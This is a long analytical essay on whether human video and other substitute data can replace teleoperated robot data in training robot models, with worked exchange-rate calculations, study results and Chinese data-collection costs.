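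NVIDIA also tried GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had never done. Average success was 40 per cent with no demonstrations, 71 per cent with one and 95 per cent with five. Docca describes the no-demonstration result more flatteringly, as completing 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a task counts as a success by Docca's measure even if the robot manages it only once in several attempts. The average is better for judging whether robot demonstrations are still necessary.

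Two further experiments used no robot demonstrations of the task. In one, a robot that had learned from watching people lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper in 65 per cent of attempts. In the other, a robot arm trained on recordings from a hand-held gripper assembled a toy truck 60 per cent of the time. But 易玉琴 notes that the model still needs some general movement data from the target robot to adapt to its body. With this design, the model would need few extra robot hours to learn more tasks from people, though it would need some for each new kind of robot.

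The ledger's row for helper models also matters here. NVIDIA had GR00T 2 assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each. On its own, it succeeded 71 to 84 times per toy. When a general reasoning model planned the work, checked progress and dealt with dropped parts, the system succeeded 97 or 98 times. Attributing that higher score to the training mix would overstate how much the human video helped.

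Nearly all of these figures come from experiments that NVIDIA designed, and 易玉琴 cautions that the results are still far from long-term, stable work in complicated factories. NVIDIA plans to release the model's weights and code in December 2026, which will let outsiders repeat the tests with one and five demonstrations. To find out what the teleoperation contributed, they would have to retrain the model without it, which is much more expensive.

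### Why the share of hours misleads

Without the human video, GR00T 2's pretraining set would contain 33,500 hours, 70 per cent of them teleoperation. Adding the video lowers that share to 5.4 per cent, though the number of robot hours stays the same. GR00T 2 used more than twice as much teleoperation as the 10,000 hours that Goldberg treated as the largest such dataset in 2025.

A share also counts every hour as equally useful. The five demonstrations that raised GR00T 2 from 40 to 95 per cent took less than three minutes per task, about a ten-millionth of the pretraining hours. GEN-1's single hour of robot data was one part in half a million, but it was the model's first data from the robot it had to control. Data can therefore be indispensable even when its share is tiny, or add little despite a large share if most of it repeats what the model already knows. Researchers can distinguish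 these cases only with a controlled comparison, in which they change the amount of one kind of data and hold the rest fixed.

A better number is the total of robot hours needed to cover a given range of tasks:

R = P + N × h

Here P is the robot hours in pretraining, N is the number of tasks and h is the robot hours for each new task. For GEN-1, taking the company's figures at face value, P is 0 and h is about 1, so 1,000 tasks would need about 1,000 robot hours. For GR00T 2, P is 23,500 and h is at most 0.05, so 1,000 tasks would need at most 23,550 robot hours. GEN-1's method uses less robot data up to about 24,700 tasks, after which GR00T 2's uses less.

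This comparison is rough because the companies tested different tasks and reached different success rates, and it leaves out the hours needed for each new type of robot. But it shows why announcements need careful reading. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, reports that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. That is little data per robot, but we can't infer P from it.

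Robots supply most of Physical Intelligence's physical data. In the formula, P apparently rose as the company collected data in more varied scenes, which is what the data-wall view predicts. GEN-1 is the best counterexample so far, because Generalist widened its range of activities while keeping robot data out of pretraining. The counterexample is weakest on h. If every new task really takes an hour on a robot, robot hours still grow in proportion to the number of tasks, and harder tasks may take more than an hour.

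### Data without robots still costs money

Generalist AI's half a million hours of data come from people who wore its devices while they worked. GEN-1 therefore doesn't show that robots can learn from material that already exists, as language models did. For GEN-0, the company had several outside partners collecting data, and it compared their recordings to decide what to ask for next.

Consistent with this, the dataset grew roughly as fast as people could record, without the sudden jump that found data can bring. It went from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to just over 500,000 in April 2026. That is a little more than 10,000 extra hours a week, close to the collection rate the company had already reported in November. The match could be partly luck, because some recordings may not have reached the training set.

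Free data can be purpose-collected too. Reka, an AI company, has released more than 10,000 hours of household footage from Claru, a network of over 100,000 people who are paid to record their activities. A university laboratory can download this footage, or NVIDIA's 100,000 hours, for free. But somebody paid for the recording, and the supply will stop growing if nobody pays for more.

GEN-1 is serious evidence against the belief that progress must wait for more teleoperation. It is much weaker evidence against the belief that progress must wait for more recordings of physical work, whoever does the work, because Generalist replaced robot hours with a very large number of human hours. Whether those human hours form a data wall depends on how their price and supply respond as developers order more.

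General-purpose models are a more radical substitute, since they learned much of what they know from found data. NVIDIA researchers gave GPT-6 Astra added software for controlling a robot and tested it on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. 易玉琴 reports that the model succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time, more often than several specialised robot models. On another simulated test, with 42 two-armed tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1.

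If the same thing happened with real robots, it would be stronger evidence for the substitution view than anything in GEN-1's ledger. But Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, far too slow to catch a slipping cup, and Anthropic didn't publish systematic success rates with its videos of Fable 5.2 controlling a real robot. The pretraining row is also blank. In November 2026, OpenAI moved the researchers on its separate robotics team into the group that builds its main models, so outsiders can't assume that Astra has never learned from robot recordings.

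GR00T is the easiest of these systems to track, because NVIDIA has given a teleoperation figure that can be compared with later versions. GR00T 2's successor would meet the training-mix threshold if it used no more than 11,750 hours of teleoperation and succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time, without demonstrations, on tasks as hard as the current 50 tasks. If NVIDIA instead doubled both the teleoperation and the human video, the robot share would stay at about 5 per cent, but the rise to 47,000 robot hours would favour the data-wall view.

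## Testing whether other data can replace robot data

NVIDIA's tests of GR00T 2 showed that human video helps a robot, but they didn't measure how much robot data the video can replace. Other groups have published enough to calculate this, and in their results an hour of video replaces anywhere from about 0.01 to more than 50 hours of robot data. The amount depends mostly on which robot data the video has to replace and on how new the test is to the robot.

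### The exchange rate and how to measure it

To test whether video can replace robot data, researchers would train one model many times with the same starting weights and computing power. Each run would use a different mix of robot hours and video hours, with some runs using no video and others no robot data. They would then test every policy on real robots, in familiar and new settings, with enough attempts to tell a real difference from luck.

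The runs without video give a curve of success against robot hours. To find the exchange rate, take a run that used R robot hours and V hours of video. Then find R′, the number of robot hours that gives the same success without any video, and calculate

exchange rate = (R′ − R) / V

Nobody has published the whole experiment at scale, but Li, Prakash and colleagues did a small version on a real robot in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026). They recorded 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as stacking and pouring, in up to ten environments, where an environment is one object against one background. They then trained policies with and without 28 hours of first-person cooking video and tested them on new objects and backgrounds.

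| Environments per task | Success with robot data only | Success with 28 hours of video added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

Demonstrations from five environments plus video worked as well as demonstrations from ten environments without it, so the video replaced five environments, or 250 demonstrations, for each task. At about a minute per demonstration, that is 4.2 hours of robot data. There were 28 hours of video, so the exchange rate for a single task is 4.2/28, or 0.15 robot hours per hour of video. But the same video served all six tasks, so it replaced 1,500 demonstrations in total, or 25 hours, which raises the rate to 0.9.

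Both numbers are rough because the success rates have margins of error of about 13 percentage points. The saving would be about 80 demonstrations per task if the true success rate for five environments with video were 13 points lower, and about 500 if it were 13 points higher.

The jump from 0.15 to 0.9 matters more than the margins. In the earlier formula R = P + N × h, video of this kind lowers h, the robot hours needed for each new task, so the total number of robot hours saved grows with N, the number of tasks. A developer who wants a robot to do one job saves far fewer hours than one who wants a robot to do a thousand.

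### Scaling curves without a comparison

Most of the well-known curves in this field can't supply an exchange rate between robot data and other data. When Generalist announced GEN-0, it used the power law described earlier to relate the amount of pretraining data to its models' error in predicting the robot's next action after post-training. It also reported that its one-billion-parameter model stopped absorbing new data while a seven-billion-parameter model kept improving. But Generalist varied only the amount of its own data, so the curve predicts the benefit of collecting more of that data and doesn't compare it with other kinds.

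The same is true of the best-known curve for human video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study NVIDIA led and published in February, collected 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software estimated the position of each wrist and finger and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The researchers pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video, then post-trained them on five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. With more pretraining video, the average task-completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

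Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted human hand movements in video held back from training. They fitted the squared error with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

and the five measurements lie almost exactly on the line. The printed formula can't be right if D is in hours, as the paper defines it, because it gives a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. Probably D is in thousands of hours or the logarithm is to base 10. Even with that corrected, a line of this form has to cross zero eventually, so nobody should extend it far beyond 20,000 hours.

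The study's final policy, which had both pretraining and a middle stage of training on matched data, improved the average success rate by 54 per cent over a policy with no pretraining. For the matched data, people and teleoperated robots performed the same 344 tabletop tasks in similar scenes, with the same cameras and motion-capture equipment. This produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. With both stages, the robot learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, and it succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Policies that lacked either stage failed at this task.

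The matched stage can't explain the rise from 0.30 to 0.71, because the researchers left it out of those runs. They still gave each policy 100 robot demonstrations of most tasks and 20 of the easiest. The whole recipe uses little robot data by teleoperation standards, but Zheng and colleagues didn't compare it with a model pretrained on thousands of hours of robot data, so nobody can calculate how much robot data the video replaced.

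### Human video against robot data, hour for hour

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, June 2026) compared two versions of the same model, one pretrained on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and the other on 5,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot. Both were then trained on 100 real-robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the two versions made similar errors in predicting the robot's movements, 0.0067 with human pretraining and 0.0071 with robot pretraining. On 25 tasks that neither had been trained on, the errors were 0.0204 and 0.0254 respectively.

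More robot data didn't help with the unpractised tasks. The error stayed near 0.025 as the robot data grew from 100 hours to 5,000, while 100 hours of human video brought it down to 0.0234. Taken literally, that is an exchange rate of more than 50 hours of robot data per hour of human video. But the robot recordings covered a limited range of laboratory tasks, which Ma and colleagues kept separate from the test tasks. The result shows that repetitive robot data is a poor basis for new tasks, and a more varied robot collection might have done much better.

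An hour of human video also contains more activity than an hour of robot data. In the 100-hour sets, the human video held about 45,000 separate movement sequences and the robot data about 8,000, because teleoperated robots move slowly and often stand idle.

The gains of 52.5 and 90 percentage points in real-robot success rates reported in the paper's abstract are over a model that had no pretraining on physical tasks and never succeeded with unfamiliar objects. Human video's advantage over robot data for pretraining is only in prediction error. The abstract is easy to misread because the sentence reporting the gains seems to compare human video with robot data.

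A later paper by much of the same group, *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026), measured success at tasks, mostly in simulation. The researchers post-trained each model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 two-armed tasks, all recorded against a plain background, then tested it with new backgrounds and table surfaces. Models pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time, against 45.6 per cent for 5,000 hours of robot data, so an hour of human video was worth more than five hours of robot data. At 100 hours, though, robot data was slightly better in the altered scenes.

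The same experiments give a far lower rate when the video has to replace demonstrations on the robot that will do the job. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 5 demonstrations per task did better than a model trained on 50 demonstrations per task and no human video. The video therefore replaced at least 45 demonstrations per task, or 2,250 across the 50 tasks. If each demonstration takes a minute, 5,000 hours of video replaced about 37 hours of robot data, a rate of a little under 0.01. The rate would rise if the developer went on to teach the robot thousands of tasks, as long as the saving per task stayed about the same.

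Ma and colleagues also tested robots on tasks without any demonstrations, this time holding the robot data fixed at 14,618 hours. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised the model's average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent, in 200 attempts per version. The model never plugged in a cable, with or without the video.

In simulation, the group also varied the amount of robot data, so we can estimate how many robot hours an hour of human video replaces. Going from 2,005 to 14,618 robot hours raised success from 2.8 to 11.5 per cent, or about three percentage points per doubling. Adding the human video then raised it to 13.9 per cent. If the robot-only trend had continued, the same gain would have taken about 11,000 more robot hours, so each hour of video replaced about a quarter of a robot hour on average. The first 15,901 hours of video replaced 0.43 robot hours each, and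 the rest replaced 0.14 each.

| Study | Data that the video replaced | Test | Robot hours replaced per hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, HumanScale | Pretraining data from a range of robots | Prediction error on unpractised tasks | Over 50 |
| Ma and colleagues, Open-HumanWAM | Pretraining data from a range of robots | Simulation, new backgrounds, after post-training | Over 5 |
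| Ma and colleagues, Open-HumanWAM | Further pretraining data beyond 14,618 robot hours | Simulation, no demonstrations | About 0.24 |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations of the tested tasks | Real robot, new objects and backgrounds | 0.15 for one task, 0.9 for six |
| Ma and colleagues, Open-HumanWAM | Demonstrations of the tested tasks | Simulation, new backgrounds | About 0.01 for 50 tasks |

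Human video substitutes well for a broad collection of other robots' experience, but much less well for practice at the job itself. Whether a low rate matters depends on how much video costs relative to robot data. If an hour of video cost a fiftieth as much as a robot hour, as in the earlier invented example, getting the same benefit from video would be much cheaper at a rate of 0.15 but twice as expensive at a rate of 0.01.

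Two features of the Open-HumanWAM experiments make the gains from larger datasets look bigger than they are. The researchers processed up to sixteen times as many examples per training step for the larger datasets, so the improvement up to 50,000 hours partly reflects extra computing. They also reported each model's best saved version on each test, which favours lucky results. The comparison of 1,000 hours of human data with 5,000 hours of robot data is less affected by the first problem, because both used the same number of examples per step.

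About 40,700 of the 50,000 hours were found data from internet video, in which software had estimated the position of the wrists. Goldberg thought in 2025 that recovering precise motion from such video would remain infeasible. These estimates aren't precise, but they appear to be good enough to help a robot with simple grippers. With a stronger version of the model, the success rate against new backgrounds rose from 29.2 per cent with no human video to 62.4 per cent with 5,000 hours and 73.2 per cent with 50,000.

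### Results that point the other way

Physical Intelligence found that human video helped only a model already trained on a lot of robot data (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*). The team recorded three to five hours of people doing each of four tasks. Each task included something that appeared only in the human recordings, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. The researchers then post-trained the company's π0.5 model on an equal mix of these recordings and robot data for the most similar task.

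Success at tidying a spice rack rose from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 per cent. The score for clearing a table rose from 53 to 63 per cent, and egg-sorting accuracy from 57 to 78 per cent. The company says performance roughly doubled overall, but on these figures it doubled only on the first two tasks.

Kareer's group then repeated the experiment on models pretrained with less of the company's robot data, down to none. Human video did not help models with little robot pretraining, but it began to help as the pretraining covered more scenes, tasks and kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that in egg sorting, pretraining on more than about 60 per cent of the robot dataset brought no further improvement in models post-trained only on robot data, but kept improving those also post-trained on human video.

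A large comparison from the Toyota Research Institute seems to contradict this. At the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026, Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, reported tests of 89 policies in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. The main robot dataset had 523 hours, and the researchers added five other sources in turn:

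- general images paired with text
- written descriptions of the robot's own movements
- 1,150 hours of data from other robots
- 2,271 hours of human video
- the robot's movements converted into short codes

The first three helped with new tasks, changed surroundings and following instructions. The movement codes brought no reliable benefit. Human video helped when a language model had captioned it. When a network instead compressed the changes between video frames into codes that stood in for actions, the video helped only if robot data was scarce, and the benefit shrank as robot data grew. Li and colleagues saw the same decline, from a gain of almost 30 points with three environments to 12.5 with ten.

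Human video became more useful with more robot data in one study and less useful in two others. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different kinds of robot data. Li and colleagues added demonstrations of the tested tasks, and Lin and colleagues added data from the robot they were testing. A robot can learn directly from such data what it would otherwise have to learn from the video. Kareer and colleagues added broad experience from other tasks, from which the model seems to have learned how human movements correspond to a robot's.

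The conflict with studies that needed no robot data is harder to resolve. For *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 minutes of human video for each of four tasks, including restacking nested cups and watering flowers with two arms. Their software erases the person's arm from the picture, draws a virtual gripper in its place and calculates where each object is relative to the hands. Policies trained on this video succeeded in 92.5 per cent of attempts on real robots, against 51.2 per cent for policies trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. When serving bread, eight minutes of human video did better than 30 minutes of teleoperation, so each minute of video replaced almost four minutes of teleoperation. Part of the gap comes from the learning method, which differed between the two kinds of policy.

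Other methods go further and generate the robot's demonstrations. The method in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) takes one human video and a scan, reconstructs the objects, adds similar ones and plans a robot's movements for each variation. From a minute of human time, it generates 2,000 robot episodes in about two and a half hours, while a teleoperator would need two hours to record 150. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 214 episodes per person-hour from human video, against 38 from teleoperation. These figures count episodes and don't measure how useful each one is for training. The 2,000 episodes made from one video share one person's way of doing the task, so they are probably much less useful than 2,000 independent demonstrations.

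### Possible reasons for the conflict

Hand tracking explains part of it. Lin and colleagues didn't extract hand movements from their human video, which they name as a limitation. When Ma and colleagues trained their model only to predict video, its success rate against new backgrounds stayed near 13 per cent however long they trained it. Adding hand movements for half of the same video raised the rate to 34.8 per cent after 20,000 training steps, and it was still rising.

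The accuracy of the hand tracking matters too. When Li and colleagues used several cameras to locate the hands in the video, and added robot data from three environments, the success rate was 41.5 per cent. It fell to 24.7 per cent when they estimated hand positions from a single camera, as they would have to for most internet video. That was still twice the 12.0 per cent without video.

But Physical Intelligence tracked hands as well, so tracking can't explain why its human video needed so much robot data. The more likely reason is that it used only a few hours of video per task and did almost nothing to make people look or move like robots. Images of people and robots produced quite different internal patterns in the model with no robot pretraining, and these patterns came to overlap as robot pretraining broadened. HumanEgo's software is designed to produce a similar overlap. Zheng and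 colleagues had more than a thousand times as much video as Physical Intelligence, along with a small set of matched recordings. Physical Intelligence didn't test whether 20,000 hours of human video could replace the robot pretraining, so its result applies to small amounts of unprocessed video and doesn't contradict what EgoScale or GEN-1 achieved with very large amounts.

Small errors in a training recipe can also make good data look useless. Ma and colleagues found that adding the robot's wrist cameras during post-training, after pretraining with a head camera alone, cut the success rate against new backgrounds from 46 per cent to about 33 per cent. They note that other groups, including Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *OpenWAM*, have reported limited or inconsistent gains from human video. A failure to transfer is weaker evidence for the data-wall view than it seems, because it may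 come from a mistake in the recipe that another group could later find.

The choice of test matters at least as much. With their stronger model, Ma and colleagues got 87 to 89 per cent success in the original plain scenes regardless of how much human video they used. Lin and colleagues found no significant effect on familiar tasks from any of their five sources. Human video would look worthless if tested only in familiar settings and very valuable if tested only with new backgrounds, and each result would be correct for the conditions tested. A factory with fixed lighting and one product may have little use for the video, but it may help a household robot that has to work in a different kitchen in every home.

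The type of hand is the least settled of the possible reasons. Most of the high exchange rates come from robots with two-fingered grippers, for which researchers can reduce a human hand to its position, its angle and how far it is open. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested hands with fingers. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of a collection of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting where the wrists would move fell by about a fifth. The errors for wrist rotation and fingertip position did not improve consistently.

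After post-training, success in simulation rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for one type of model and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for another. That is 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts, which could easily be luck.

Zheng and colleagues had more success with finger data. Policies pretrained only on wrist movements did badly in their tests, especially with cards and tongs, so the finger data must have taught the robot something. They had about ten times as much video as Yuan and colleagues and judged the policies after post-training, when robot demonstrations could have corrected the fine movements. Both groups' results would make sense if human video teaches a robot roughly how to use its fingers and the robot's own data teaches it exactly how to make contact. To check this, researchers would have to vary the number of robot demonstrations on a finger-heavy task and calculate the exchange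 rate for each number.

### Objections to substitute data

In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues against replacing real robot data with substitutes. He compares simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either, because a person has to design a way to connect each substitute to the real robot. The robot can then learn only behaviours that the substitute, the connection and the robot all allow. Levine expects this to get worse as models improve, since more capable models are better at distinguishing substitute data from real data. Developers can hide the differences, but this also hides information the model could have used. He would still add substitute data to a large amount of real robot data, as an extra source of knowledge.

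HumanEgo is an example of what Levine means by a bridge. Its software assumes that an object stays fixed in the hand once grasped, which works for a cup but not for a pen rolled between the fingers. The Physical Intelligence study, which Levine co-authored, followed the order he recommends, with robot data first and human video second.

But the same study is evidence against his claim about more capable models. As pretraining broadened, the model's internal patterns for people and robots became more alike, even though nobody had hidden the differences between them. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar convergence as human video increased, but only in models that predict movements alone, not in those that also predict video. GEN-1 is stronger evidence against Levine's view, since it was pretrained entirely on what he would call a substitute.

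Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, objects in particular to using video as a substitute for robot data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch and force, which a camera doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips struggle even to light a match. He says speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures in a useful form, whereas they have no comparable experience with touch.

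One reply to Brooks is that a robot doesn't have to learn force from video if it can learn it from its own demonstrations. In EgoScale, after post-training on real robot data, the robot performed better on all five tasks, including the syringe, if it had first been pretrained on video. Brooks could still cite EgoStudy, where fingertip errors didn't improve, and Open-HumanWAM, where the robot never plugged in the cable. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether their video had taught the robot how to move when pouring, their most complex task.

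If Brooks is right, the exchange rate should be close to zero on tasks that require a sense of touch, even when it is high on tasks such as moving cups. But that result would be evidence only against using video as the substitute. People can wear sensors that record touch, and those recordings would still replace recordings of robots.

There is also the practical objection that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset how much it will help. The number of hours is a poor guide. The 28 hours of cooking video that Li and colleagues used led to 41.5 per cent success, while 145 hours of laboratory recordings led to 19.4 per cent. In *SiMDex* (2026), a study of robot hands with fingers, a baseline policy's score fell from 50.9 to 40.8 per cent as the robot data grew to about 25 hours, though the last data added came from early teleoperation and was of lower quality.

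Counting tasks and scenes as well as hours helps a little. Ma and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in hours raised success against new backgrounds by almost five points more when the extra hours brought new tasks and scenes than when they didn't.

Zheng and colleagues propose prediction error as a better measure because it closely tracked the robot's performance as their dataset grew. Yuan and colleagues also found that lower error went with higher success. But both groups compared larger and smaller samples of one collection, whereas a buyer has to choose between different collections. In the WorldToken experiments described earlier, reducing error by a sixth raised success by only about one percentage point. For now, the dependable way to value a dataset is to train on a sample of it and count how often a robot succeeds, which took Li and colleagues 3,480 attempts on real hardware.

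## Tracking the cost of a usable demonstration

An hour of human video that replaces only a tenth of an hour of robot data is still the better buy if it costs less than a tenth as much. To make that comparison, a developer needs to know what each kind of data costs per usable hour, after discarding footage that can't be used for training. If data is a binding limit, that cost should rise as buyers order more.

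### From a recorded hour to a usable one

The basic calculation is

cost per usable hour = (labour + equipment + processing) / fraction of hours kept

where each cost is for one recorded hour. Dividing the result by the exchange rate then gives the cost of replacing one hour of robot data.

The fraction of footage kept can matter more than any other term in the formula. If an hour of video costs 120 yuan (about $18) to record and process, a usable hour costs 150 yuan when the vendor keeps 80 per cent of its footage, 240 when it keeps half and 1,200 when it keeps a tenth. These fractions come from Yuan Rizheng, founder of the Chinese data company EgoScale (unrelated to NVIDIA's study of that name). In an interview with 向欣 (2026), *对话 EgoScale 创始人*, he claimed 80 per cent for his own company and said that many others manage only 50 or even 10. The online retailer JD.com claims 95 per cent,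 according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. Vendors have an incentive to quote high fractions, and they may not all count rejected footage at the same stage.

In a small test described in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, the journalist 易玉琴 (2026) signed up with a crowdsourcing platform run by Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot. 易玉琴 spent half an hour wiping tables and doing similar chores, and the platform approved a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. A customer may later reject some of the approved footage because the movements are incomplete or the task is wrong. The hours recorded, approved by the platform and accepted by the customer are therefore different totals, and a vendor can advertise the largest.

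The cost of a usable hour also depends on whether the vendor rejects bad footage before or after labelling it. Suppose recording costs 100 yuan an hour, labelling costs 600, and half the footage is bad. A usable hour then costs 100/0.5 + 600, or 800 yuan, if the vendor rejects the bad half before labelling, and 700/0.5, or 1,400 yuan, if it does so afterwards. Mifeng avoids part of this loss by paying only for approved time, so dividing its wage bill by the fraction kept would adjust for rejected footage twice.

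The collector's wage is far lower than the cost of the data, though people often quote it as that cost. A seamstress interviewed by 易玉琴 gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera while she does her normal job. Scroll.in describes a woman in her fifties who films her housework for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that companies offer about the same to people who record with hand-held grippers. Mifeng's advertised 45 yuan includes the top daily bonus. The basic rate is 20 yuan per approved hour, and collectors rent the equipment for 19 to 39 yuan a day. Someone who recorded for six hours and had four approved would take home 41 to 61 yuan without a bonus.

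The cost of teaching a robot one new task depends on how much data the task needs, as well as on the data's hourly price. At 1,000 yuan per teleoperated hour, GEN-1's one hour of data would cost 1,000 yuan, while GR00T 2's five demonstrations, which took under three minutes, would cost less than 50 yuan. A developer could therefore report a twentyfold saving even if the price of data hadn't changed.

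Demonstrations don't have a standard length. AgiBot's last 10.7 seconds on average, so at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, each one costs 1.5 to 3 yuan. The price per demonstration will fall if recordings get shorter, even if the hourly price stays the same, so price per hour is the safer measure.

### Why the published figures conflict

Most of the public prices come from China, where data companies sell to robot makers, AI laboratories and each other. In November 2026, 易玉琴 gave price ranges for data collected with and without a robot. The higher range matches the one in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (Inside China's Machine, 2026), a newsletter's attempt to estimate the production cost of teleoperated data. It also roughly matches the AgiBot sales that Chen reported in *Hype or real cash flow*. But an expert quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cost of preparing first-person video far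 above its apparent selling price. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) repeats that estimate without naming the expert.

| Date | Kind of data | What the figure measures | Yuan per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Teleoperation | Selling price | Up to several hundred | Chen |
| July 2026 | Teleoperation | Selling price | 500–1,000 | *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* |
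| October 2026 | First-person video | Cost of recording | About 100 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | First-person video | Cost of preparing it for training | 500–700 | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | Data collected without a robot | Selling price | 100–300 | 易玉琴 |
| November 2026 | Teleoperation | Selling price | 500–1,000 | 易玉琴 |

If the recording and preparation costs should be added together, an hour of finished video costs 600 to 800 yuan to make, but it apparently sells for 100 to 300. The most likely explanation is that the two figures describe different products. Some buyers want ordinary footage for pretraining, while others want the exact position of every finger, a written description of each action and a human check of the result. ChinaTalk's expert was discussing footage made to order, where the customer may specify the lighting, the background and particular movements.

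Resale could also explain part of the gap. A vendor that spends 700 yuan on an hour of video and sells it to four customers at 200 yuan each makes a small profit. But buyers of made-to-order footage may insist on exclusive rights, and then the vendor loses money unless a single customer covers the whole cost.

Hand-held grippers probably belong near the bottom of the table. Their data counts as collected without a robot, wages are about the same as for video, and *AoE* (2026), a paper on collecting video with smartphones, puts the equipment at $300 to $800 per person. Teleoperation equipment costs over $50,000. Gripper data may also need less preparation, since the device is already shaped like a robot's gripper and software doesn't have to infer the movements of ten fingers.

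### What a teleoperated hour costs to make

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* gives the best public estimate of production costs, using figures from AgiBot, whose Shanghai data centre had 200 robots by May 2026, each with at least one operator. The estimate starts from a reporter's visit in June 2025, when one robot practising in a mock drinks shop produced about 200 clips a day. At 10.7 seconds per clip, a full working day produced about 36 minutes of data.

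At that rate, one usable hour takes 1.7 days of a robot's time and 13 to 16 hours of an operator's. Labour costs 265 to 416 yuan at wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour. The newsletter prices the robot at 308,100 yuan, the average that Leju, another Chinese manufacturer, received for its main humanoid in 2025. Spread over three years, that price adds 473 yuan to each usable hour. The total is 740 to 890 yuan before rent, labelling and quality checks, so a company selling at 500 to 1,000 yuan would make little profit and might well lose money.

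The newsletter also has a much higher estimate. AgiBot's centre recorded about a million clips in its first nine months, or some 3,700 a day. If it had 100 robots throughout, each produced under seven minutes of data a day, and a usable hour cost 3,990 to 4,800 yuan. This is probably too high, because a new centre takes time to reach full output and the calculation includes the cost of a full crew for every robot on every day of the week, even for robots that stood idle. The lower estimate is safer to use, although it is based on one day at one station.

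Both estimates show how much costs could fall without lower wages or cheaper robots. According to the newsletter, an earlier DeepMind project collected roughly 390 hours of data from 13 robots in 17 months, or about three and a half minutes per robot per day. AgiBot's drinks station collected ten times as much per robot per day. A data centre that kept all its robots as busy as its busiest one could cut its cost per hour of data several-fold.

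Cheaper robots would also lower the cost. Y Combinator's *Sensei robotics training data at scale*, a startup's sales pitch, puts a teleoperation set-up at $40,000 or more. In *a year of robotics in 10 minutes*, PrismaX expects a new $1,499 arm to bring a complete collection station below $4,000, though the company hadn't yet tested the arm. At AgiBot's best rate, a $4,000 station that lasted three years would add only about 40 yuan to the cost of each usable hour. That would roughly halve the total, from 740–890 yuan to about 310–460, although two simple arms can't record everything a humanoid can.

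Labour would then be nearly the whole cost, and wages vary widely between countries. Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* puts the cost of a trained American operator at $25 to $50 an hour and their output at 30 to 60 usable demonstrations an hour. That is around a dollar per demonstration, compared with about one yuan of labour for each of AgiBot's clips. A developer that moves its collection from California to Shanghai will report a steep but one-time fall in costs.

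### Whether the price is falling

The prices in the table cover only seven months, which is too short to show a trend. The 500-to-1,000-yuan range for teleoperation is the same in July and November, but people in the industry may only have been repeating the same figure.

Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that pays people to wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes, offers a rough comparison over a longer period. Its founder, Yuan Yuguang, describes its growth in 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. The first order, in 2025, was for 200 hours. By the end of that year the company had 20,000 hours and revenue of about $1 million, or $50 per hour collected. In November 2026 it had nearly 2 million hours, could collect up to 450,000 a month and was forecasting annual recurring revenue of about $250 million.

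Maxinsights' revenue forecast comes to $46 per hour of data if divided by the 5.4 million hours it would collect in a year at full capacity, or $125 if divided by the 2 million hours it actually has. Neither figure is a true price, because the company may sell the same hour to several customers. The product has also improved. Maxinsights now tracks hands to within millimetres and says it had no clear idea of quality in early 2025, so an hour as good as today's might have cost far more then.

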